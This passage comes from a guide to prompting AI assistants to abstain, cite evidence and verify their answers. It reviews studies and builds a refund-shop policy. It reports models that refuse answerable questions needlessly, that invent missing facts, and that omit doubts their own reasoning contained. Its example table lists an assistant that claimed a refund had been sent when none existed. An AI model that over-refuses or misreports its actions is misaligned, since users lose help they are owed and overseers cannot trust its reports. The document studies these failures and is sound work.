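Describing the situation ("if no option is valid") worked best for every model. Telling the models to abstain if uncertain made three of the six slightly or clearly worse than the penalty alone. One likely reason is that a model may be quite certain of its answer even when no option is valid. If it works out that the answer is 42 and 42 isn't among the options, an instruction about uncertainty gives it no reason to abstain. An instruction to abstain if no option is valid does, because the model can check that condition.

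The size of the penalty made almost no difference. With the best wording, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of cases at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. This is weaker evidence that the model ignores the stakes than it looks, because if a right answer stays at 4 points, those penalties only raise the confidence needed to justify answering from 11% to 33%. A model that detects that the right answer is missing should abstain at all three penalties, and one that is highly confident in a wrong option should answer at all three.

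Every model still picked some wrong options. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 only with the best wording, and they picked wrong options in 10.2% and 19.4% of cases. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so in 42.2%. This part of the experiment also can't show whether the wording makes models abstain when a correct option is available, because none of the questions had one. A model that always abstained would have had a perfect score.

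### Whether models obey a stated threshold

Strong models respond to a threshold stated in the prompt, but not enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The next table gives the score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

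| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Consistency check, no rule | Consistency check and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The check alone did about as well as the rule or better, but it required two extra calls to the model.

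How often a model abstains also depends on wording other than the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to pick one of four options only if they were more than a given percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. The prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 prompts on Gemma, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. One replacement prompt presented abstaining as a request for help from another model. GPT-4o abstained too often, on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A random pick among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained at that threshold.

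The most careful test, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), covers smaller models. It separated the threshold from the words that tell a model how to abstain, which earlier prompts had mixed. The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and gave the number of points for abstaining. Another version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The main set of 12 models consisted of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The table shows how often they abstained on 500 short factual questions.

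| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With reply line, t = 50% | With reply line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The reply line had a very large effect on the models' behaviour, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 models abstained slightly less when the rule was stricter. Other changes of wording at a threshold of 75% also had more effect than changing the threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold led to 55%.

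Moon also checked individual questions. A model that follows the rule can't skip a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer it at 90%, unless its belief about the answer has changed. With the basic prompt, models broke the rule in this way across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst model did so on 40%. In another test, the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but the threshold still barely affected their abstentions on real questions.

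When the reply line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, the model was declining questions it could handle, so the increase doesn't show that it had become careful. With the reply line and a threshold of 50%, the 12 models answered only 7% of the questions and were right on 82% of those. Moon compared this with a threshold applied by software. The model always answers, and a separate prompt then asks it whether the answer is correct. A program converts its response into a probability, using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is too low. The program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. With a penalty of 1, that is about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the reply line.

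A serious weakness of the software threshold is that the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon set it up on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than never answering. In the reverse direction, which was easier, it was cautious and did well. Even with matching questions, its advantage was clear only at a threshold of 50%.

These models are far smaller than the ones in commercial assistants, and the four leading models did move in the right direction. The earlier work that Moon reviews is also mixed. RiskEval found that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed, while Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more as it grew. In Wu and colleagues' study, models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the score in separate steps. A prompt author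 who wants a percentage to affect the model's behavior should therefore ask for the confidence estimate separately, and test whether raising the percentage changes anything.

### Questions that have no answer

Abstaining is clearly right when a question can't be answered at all. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The team also made school arithmetic problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

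Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then calculated with them. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to say so.

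This fits the argument about incentives. In a series of models published at successive stages of training, abstention fell at the stage that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Training of this kind typically does not reward a model for noticing that a problem has no solution. However, the reasoning models in the comparison are from early 2025, and makers of later ones may have corrected for this.

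A system prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without significantly reducing the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Like Kim and Jung's best instruction, it named conditions instead of a general state of doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues still consider it unlikely to fix the underlying weakness. Their scoring was also generous, because it counted a reply with caveats or a partial answer as an abstention. The small model that did the scoring agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

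### Abstentions that were not needed

The same kind of prompt can make a model skip questions it could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added an "Unknown" option that was never correct.

| Model and problem set | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
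|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation". Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model generated text saying it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options lowered accuracy by no more than 4.2 points.

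When the team removed the "Unknown" option and asked the skipped questions again, the models got about 66% of them right. A coin toss gets 50% of true-or-false questions right, so if the models knew some answers and guessed the others at random, they knew only about a third of them (0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66). The team nevertheless takes the result as proof that the models could answer and that the abstentions were a bias. By the threshold rule, skipping questions with a 66% chance of success is a mistake when an error loses 1 point, but the right choice when it loses 2 or more. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence of a bias. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", its reasoning had already reached the correct label, according to a separate program that read it.

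In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) varied multiple-choice questions from medical exams in two ways, by adding an option to abstain and by deleting a detail essential to the answer. Adding the option changed the models' behaviour more than deleting the detail did. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning added little. Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an explicit option to abstain makes models safer.

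That conclusion needs some care because a model without the option cannot abstain, so the option is bound to have the larger effect on abstention. Adding the option may also inflate their measure of uncertainty, which counts how many options the model still considers plausible. A careful doctor would abstain more often if the patient's history were incomplete, but an extra box on the form would make little difference. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that some of the added caution would apply to questions the models could have answered.

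The share of abstentions that lose a correct answer varies a great deal between models and tasks. We can estimate it from SimpleQA by comparing a model's normal results with its results when told always to guess. GPT-5-mini normally left 63% of the questions unanswered, and guessing raised its accuracy by only 6 points, so roughly one abstention in eleven lost a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third unanswered and gained 9 points from guessing, so its share was about one in four. Both models were therefore right to skip these questions if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

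### What happens inside the model

If a model's reasoning can contain doubt, or even the right answer, that its reply leaves out, the fault lies partly in how the model uses that information to decide whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for that decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions of each kind.

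Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The team took the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words. A positive margin means that the model favours answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was lower for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time, so the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions across models, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

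Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable valve to each component of the model. They trained the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every valve open in one run and closed in another. The components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose valves did not yield to this push. Components that favour answering build up a lead in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to overturn it. Strengthening the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated false abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

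Much of the lost information is recoverable. A small program that read the activity of these components was 12.2 points more accurate than the model itself at deciding whether to answer, and it made 2.5 times fewer false abstentions. The program needs labelled questions and access to the model's internals, and customers of closed models don't have that access.

The study didn't vary the wording of instructions, but it suggests why a small change in wording can make a model abstain too widely. If a line such as "or with 'I abstain'" raises the score of the abstaining words by a similar amount for every question, the model will abstain more even on questions it can answer. That would explain Moon's experiment, where one line raised abstention from 20% to 91% and the threshold then made no difference. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

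### How people respond

Users also reward guessing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system answered every question or refused occasionally or often, with or without giving a reason.

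People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but still preferred them to refusals. They didn't consider the answers of a system that sometimes refused any more accurate than those of a system that never did. Participants who strongly disliked ambiguity rated the refusing systems lower overall and were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

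When refusals were rare, people were more satisfied with them if the system explained that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Explanations didn't help when refusals were frequent, so polite explanations can't make up for a prompt that causes many unneeded abstentions.

The researchers chose the questions, so participants were rating answers they didn't need. Someone who had ruined a kettle by using the wrong voltage might rate a confident false answer differently. But most customers rate a chat before they find out whether the advice was right. A shop that tunes its assistant on those ratings would be rewarding confident guesses, the same mistake as giving no credit for "I don't know" on a test.

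For general questions, the refund shop could add this to its policy:

> If the documents do not cover a general question, answer it only if you know the relevant fact. If the answer depends on a detail the customer has not given, ask for that detail. If you do not know, say "I don't know" and name what the customer would need to check.

The wording names the situations and the replies, and leaves out a percentage because the model might ignore it. The assistant could ask for the voltage printed on the kettle's base. The shop should test the new lines on general questions that the assistant already answers well, since an instruction to abstain can make it stop answering them.

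## Rules for evidence and checking

When a customer asks whether a shop takes back opened headphones, the refund assistant's model can produce a plausible answer because it was trained on many shops' return policies, but only this shop's documents can support an answer. An evidence rule specifies which claims need support from such documents and what the model should do without it. A checking rule specifies how the model should test an answer before sending it.

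### The parts of an evidence rule

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to specify which claims require a source, how much evidence is enough, and what the model should do if it finds none. A model that can search also needs a rule for when to stop searching.

For drafting tasks such as slides or customer summaries, OpenAI's sample prompt requires sources for concrete claims about products, customers, figures and dates, and leaves the rest of the wording to the model. If there is little support, the model should write a generic draft with placeholders or labelled assumptions. The refund assistant's prompt could require sources only for amounts, dates, what the policy allows, and anything that has happened to an order. The assistant would then need a delivery record to write "Your kettle arrived on 3 May" but no source to write "I'm sorry it broke".

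Enough evidence is harder to define. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a document stating only that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. In the refund shop, the assistant needs to know the delivery date and whether the customer has opened the box, as well as the 30-day limit for unopened goods.

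Sufficient documents can still be wrong. A policy page from last year may give a clear answer that no longer applies. The definition doesn't require the documents to be correct, because nobody has the true answer to check them against when the question is asked.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells a customer-service model to ask for "the smallest missing field", such as an order number, when evidence is missing. Another sample, under the heading "Define missing-evidence behavior", tells the model to use the minimum evidence needed for a correct answer, cite it and stop. Despite the heading, this doesn't cover missing evidence, so an author who copies it still has to write an instruction for when a search finds nothing.

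### Supported, contradicted and not found

When the assistant compares a claim with the records, there are three possible outcomes. Suppose a customer asks, "Did you refund my £40?"

| Outcome | What the records contain | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A £40 refund issued on Monday | "Yes, we issued £40 on Monday." |
| Contradicted | A refund request that staff declined on Monday | "No. Staff declined the request on Monday." |
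| Not found | No refund, in payment records that end on Sunday | "I can't see a refund, but my records end on Sunday. I'll ask staff to check." |

OpenAI warns that absence of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no". A search can come back empty because the record doesn't exist or because the search missed it. If it doesn't exist, the search will certainly find nothing. If it does, the search finds nothing only as often as it misses. So:

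> odds that the record exists after an empty search = odds before the search × miss rate

Suppose that before a search, a record is as likely to exist as not. If the search misses 30% of existing records, an empty result still leaves a 23% chance that the record exists (0.3 ÷ 1.3). If it misses 1%, the chance falls to about 1%, and "no" is a reasonable answer. The prompt author usually knows which records are complete, information the model usually lacks. The refund policy could therefore state that an order number missing from the order list doesn't exist, and that after any other empty search the assistant should say what it searched and that it found nothing.

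The opposite mistake is to treat a claim that the policy contradicts as one that the policy doesn't cover. If a customer writes that the shop allows 60 days and the policy allows 30, the assistant should correct the figure rather than just say it can't confirm it.

These distinctions are difficult for models. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions with flawed source material. Even for leading models, refusal accuracy fell below 50% when questions involved several documents. Detecting a flaw and identifying its type were separate skills, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved performance. A model may therefore correctly refuse to answer but give the customer the wrong reason.

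Source material also rarely records what is not the case. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave models unanswerable questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and let them search. Only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved indicated that the question had no answer. Models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved evidence indicated this, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups differ, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Adding ten artificial documents per query indicating that there was no answer raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search rarely ranked them highly. A shop with twenty policy pages has less of a ranking problem, and could add a statement that it doesn't match competitors' prices.

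### Filling gaps and strengthening the source

Giving a model documents can make it less cautious. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents answered some of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

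The models were also right in 35–62% of the cases where the documents were insufficient, through memory, lucky guesses on yes/no questions, or filling in a missing step. A general assistant that blocked all answers in these cases would lose many correct ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2–10%. A strict rule would do less harm at the refund shop, because nobody could tell whether a guess about its policy was right.

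A plain instruction prevents most gap-filling, in which a model answers a question that its reference material doesn't cover. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions and supplied material that covered only some of the parts. For example, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the material covers only the first and third parts, which could lead a model to answer "yes, it's free" to the second. The rule added to the prompt began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say so if the material didn't cover a part.

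| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule | Claude Haiku 4.5, with rule | Llama 3.1 8B, no rule | Llama 3.1 8B, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on a part the material didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a part it did cover | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a part it did cover | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The rule also made the smaller model abstain in some cases where it didn't need to. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the source. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". These errors are easy to miss. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same responses, the rate of added claims under the rule rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The study has only 30 cases, all by one author, but the effect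 on gap-filling is far too large to be chance. A prompt writer could add a line telling the model to keep words such as "most", "usually" and "may" when they affect the answer, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

The same kind of instruction is much less effective when a source is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different passages. In one version, none of the five passages contained the answer. In another, one passage contained a false answer. For example, one question asked who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the passage replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer throughout. When the models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered no more than 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a false one was present. Of those answers,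 63% repeated the false answer.

The models were following the instruction, since the passage contained enough information to answer. Telling a model to check for sufficient information can't help when a document is false and nothing else in the input contradicts it. The shop has to keep its policy pages current, and it can date each page so that the assistant prefers the newer one when two disagree. These models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may notice more errors.

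### An instruction, a gate, or both

Software outside the model can also block answers that seem to lack support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a gate of this kind, and with the two combined. The gate never asks the model whether it is sure. It collects three scores between 0 and 1:

- agreement, the share of three separate responses that give the majority answer;
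- stability, the overlap between responses to the question and to a rewording of it;
- coverage, the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents.

> support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) ÷ 3

The gate blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55. Three OpenAI models, all now old, were given 50 questions. Only 10 were answerable, so a perfect system would abstain on 80%. The other 40 had either no relevant evidence, contradictory sources, documents on the right subject that lacked the answer, or a user demanding a confident reply. Each cell in the table gives the hallucination rate (the share of all questions where the model answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained), followed by the abstention rate.

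| Safeguard | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38%, 42% | 30%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| Instruction | 0%, 82% | 0%, 82% | 6%, 76% |
| Gate | 20%, 60% | 18%, 62% | 24%, 56% |
| Both | 0%, 82% | 0%, 82% | 4%, 78% |

The gate cut GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 50% to 10% on questions where the user pressured the model. It blocked none of the ten answerable questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each abstained on one of those ten, and the combined system made the same mistake.

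When sources contradicted each other, the gate still let GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer 70% of the questions. It measures whether an answer is steady and uses the documents' words, so a model that picks one source and sticks to it can pass. The lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for coverage, which give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini abstained on all ten of these questions.

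Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The table doesn't support this for the two stronger models, where the instruction alone did exactly as well. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate made a difference of one answer in fifty. A second test gives better evidence for a gate. Given 100 questions and no documents, GPT-3.5-turbo obeyed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, while the gate blocked all 100 answers. But that test counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were correct, so such a gate would probably also stop the refund assistant from answering general questions about kettles. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, with little benefit for a shop whose model follows instructions reliably.

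### When to search again

OpenAI calls its rule for repeated searches a retrieval budget. The rule allows further searches to fill specific gaps in the evidence, but not to support wording that the model can safely make more general. If the refund assistant knows that a parcel arrived on Tuesday but not which courier brought it, it can write "your parcel arrived on Tuesday" without searching for the courier's name. A separate sample prompt tells the model to check after each result whether it can now answer the core request, and not to put fewer searches ahead of correctness.

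OpenAI gives no measurements for this advice, but Xie and colleagues do. On average across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. They also varied the number of searches that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept getting worse up to the maximum of nineteen. Each search gives the model another chance to find something that looks like an answer.

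Telling six of the models that abstention was a valid response raised correct abstention by 10 points and lowered scores on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Worked examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention by 13.2 points and lowered scores on answerable questions by 1.8. Direct comparisons of instructions and examples are rare. In this one, examples did slightly better on average, although Qwen3-235B did much better with the instruction (68.8% against 59.9%).

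Too little searching causes a different problem. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that searches repeatedly, but also reports on a simpler design that retrieves five documents once and puts them in the prompt. All three models scored lower with those documents than with none. When the right document wasn't among the five, its absence led the two Qwen models to decline, even where they might have answered from memory.

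A separate model can judge after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) rarely stopped the search too early, with a false-positive rate of 6.44%, but it labeled the evidence insufficient in 31.6% of the cases where it was sufficient. Each such mistake leads to another search, so a cautious judge still needs a limit on the number of searches.

### No invented facts, but many refusals

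Eliav, who also tested essays under long lists of rules, ran a second experiment in July 2026 on how models handle long documents. The text described thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could know the facts from training, and its versions ranged from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact the text stated, and some for a fact it never gave. Others asked whether a false value was right, such as a width of 500 thousand kilometres for a star when the text gave 412 thousand.

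None of the 5,760 responses to questions about absent facts contained an invented answer. But there were only 120 different questions, each put to up to five models three times in each of four formats, so this is weaker evidence than 5,760 different questions would give. The scoring also counted any refusal as correct, so a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly. This objection is weak for texts of up to 64,000 tokens, because the same models answered 98–100% of the questions about stated facts.

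The models refused more often when the texts were longer. The table shows the share of false-value questions that they declined to answer. All these refusals were unnecessary, because the text contained the true value.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
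| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

Eliav's summary describes refusals rising to 79–90% near the models' limits, but only the two Claude models reached that range. Haiku's result is odd. At 64,000 tokens it could find facts in the text and answered nearly all the plain questions, but it refused 70.4% of the questions that required correcting a false fact.

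The instructions may be part of the reason. The paper doesn't include the prompt for this experiment, but it describes many of Sonnet 5's failures on plain questions as the literal answer "insufficient information", which suggests that the prompt included that phrase as an option. If it did, Haiku may have treated a value that conflicted with the text as a value the text didn't contain. Length must matter too, since Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens. The refund shop can guard against both causes by supplying only the relevant pages and by including customers' false claims in its test questions.

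### Checks that bring new information

A model told to "check your answer before replying" checks it against the same knowledge and documents it used to write the answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often ended up with worse answers, and that some earlier studies reporting improvements had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In Chain-of-Verification, a method that Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta proposed the same year, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its facts, answers them separately and then revises the draft. In the stronger versions, the model answers the questions without the draft in its context, so it is less likely to copy a mistake from it. The method reduced false statements in their tests, although the model still relied only on what it had learned in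 training.

Whether a review helps depends on how good the answers were beforehand:

> change in accuracy = share wrong × share of those repaired − share right × share of those spoiled

Suppose a review corrects half of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. A model that starts at 90% accuracy gains 5 points and loses 4.5. A model that starts at 95% gains 2.5 and loses 4.75, so the same review lowers its accuracy.

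The second passes Setiawan tested have this problem. In one, the model also answered from memory, without the passages, and abstained if it was fairly confident and the two answers differed. In another, a small separate program checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

| Policy | Questions answered when a passage is false | Questions answered when the passages are good | Correct answers lost |
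|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | baseline |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Extra reasoning helped only slightly, and most of the benefit came from one of the three models, Phi-4-mini. Comparing with the models' memory stopped most of the false answers but also removed half of the correct ones. The models answered only 12% of the questions in the false-passage test correctly from memory, so disagreement with memory was poor evidence that a passage was false.

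Asking a model to first assess whether a question has an answer also helps only a little. Xie and colleagues found that this raised correct abstention to 61.5%, from 60.2% with the plain instruction, and that each correct response cost about 20% more. Self-correction did somewhat better on formatting rules, where Vasileva found that it helped two of three models.

A check is more useful when its result doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

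| Check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Check your answer" | Nothing from outside | Any error the model makes again |
| Reread the clause behind each claim | The exact wording | A clause that is out of date |
| Calculate with a program | The right result for the inputs | Wrong inputs |
| Run a test or look up the payment | What actually happened | Whatever the test or record leaves out |

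OpenAI recommends giving GPT-5.5 tools to check its work. A coding agent should test the behaviour it changed and check that the program still builds. A model that makes a slide or web page should inspect the rendered result. If the model can't run a check, it should explain why and describe the next best one.

A second model can compare an answer with its source, but it also needs testing. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 20 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. Most disagreements were about wording slightly stronger than the source's. RAGAS, a standard automatic score for faithfulness to documents, was worse because it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a shop that used it to filter replies would penalise the assistant for admitting a gap.

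Checks also take time and money. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 warns that Astra tends to test thoroughly before finishing a coding task and may run broader tests than small tasks require. The suggested prompt tells it not to write tests that would only repeat the code when a change is minor and reversible. OpenAI doesn't say how much this saves. For search, Xie and colleagues found that raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

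The refund assistant has a few claims that justify a check every time, and tools that can settle them:

> Before stating a refund amount or a deadline, calculate it from the account data with the calculator tool. After issuing a refund, read the payment record and report what it shows. Repeat a check only if the data change or the check fails.

A question about opening hours needs one look at the right page.

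## A policy written and tested from start to finish

The refund shop can now replace its patch list. Staff start by listing the assistant's past failures and deciding what would have prevented each one, because many of the corrections don't belong in the prompt. The shop, its failures and its test results are invented for illustration.

### Sorting the past failures

| Past failure | Group | Correction |
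|---|---|---|
| Refused to take back a coat from the sale | Covered by a general rule | Answer from the shop's documents, not from what other shops do |
| Wrote "your refund is on its way" when the account showed no payment | Covered by a general rule | Report an action only after its record confirms it |
| Promised £40 to a customer who kept insisting | Fixed rule | Never promise a refund that the records don't support |
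| Said there was no refund, though its payment records ended on Sunday | Fixed rule | Say where it looked and that it found nothing |
| Turned away a customer whose lamp was a present | One worked example | Ask for the order number |
| Accepted an opened toaster because only five days had passed | One worked example | Apply both conditions, time and packaging |
| Sent a refund to a fraudster's card | Code | The payment system blocks cards that didn't pay for the order |
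| Refunded a gift-card purchase to a bank card | Code | The payment system returns money to the gift card |
| Gave the wrong end date for Christmas returns | Not worth a rule | Staff correct the date in the documents |
| Began several replies with "Certainly" | Not worth a rule | None |

The policy doesn't need a separate line about the coat, because the assistant wrongly applied a practice common at other shops. The returns page can state that sale goods follow the usual rules, and customers can read it there too.

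*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" policy, and recommends enforcing it in software whenever someone can define it exactly. The fraud rule can be enforced in software because a card either paid for the order or didn't, but the rule about exceptions stays in the prompt because recognizing a request for one requires interpretation.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on each action an agent proposes. The checks rely on tool results and users' messages, never on the model's own claims. The shop should accept a user's message as evidence that a customer agreed to a replacement, but not that staff approved a refund. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes a case like this among its 41 tasks in simulated companies. A user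 writes that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning but nobody has recorded it yet, and asks the agent to confirm it to the customer.

### The finished policy

> You answer refund questions for a shop's customers, in one to three sentences.
>
> 1. Base every statement about refund rules, orders, amounts and dates on the shop's documents or the customer's account, never on what other shops do. Keep conditions such as "unopened" and "usually".
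> 2. If the records contradict the customer, give the correct fact.
> 3. An order number missing from the order list does not exist. After any other empty search, say where you looked and that you found nothing.
> 4. Calculate amounts and deadlines with the calculator.
> 5. Never promise a refund that the documents and account do not support.
> 6. Report an action as complete only after its record confirms it.
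> 7. If one missing detail would settle the question, mark the reply "unknown" and ask for that detail.
> 8. Pass the case to staff if the documents do not settle a refund question, or if the customer disputes a record or asks for an exception.
> 9. Answer general product questions only if you know the relevant fact. Otherwise, mark the reply "unknown" and name what to check.
>
> Example: A customer has opened a working toaster that arrived five days ago. The documents allow 30 days for unopened goods. Reply: "I'm sorry, but we can only take it back unopened."
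>
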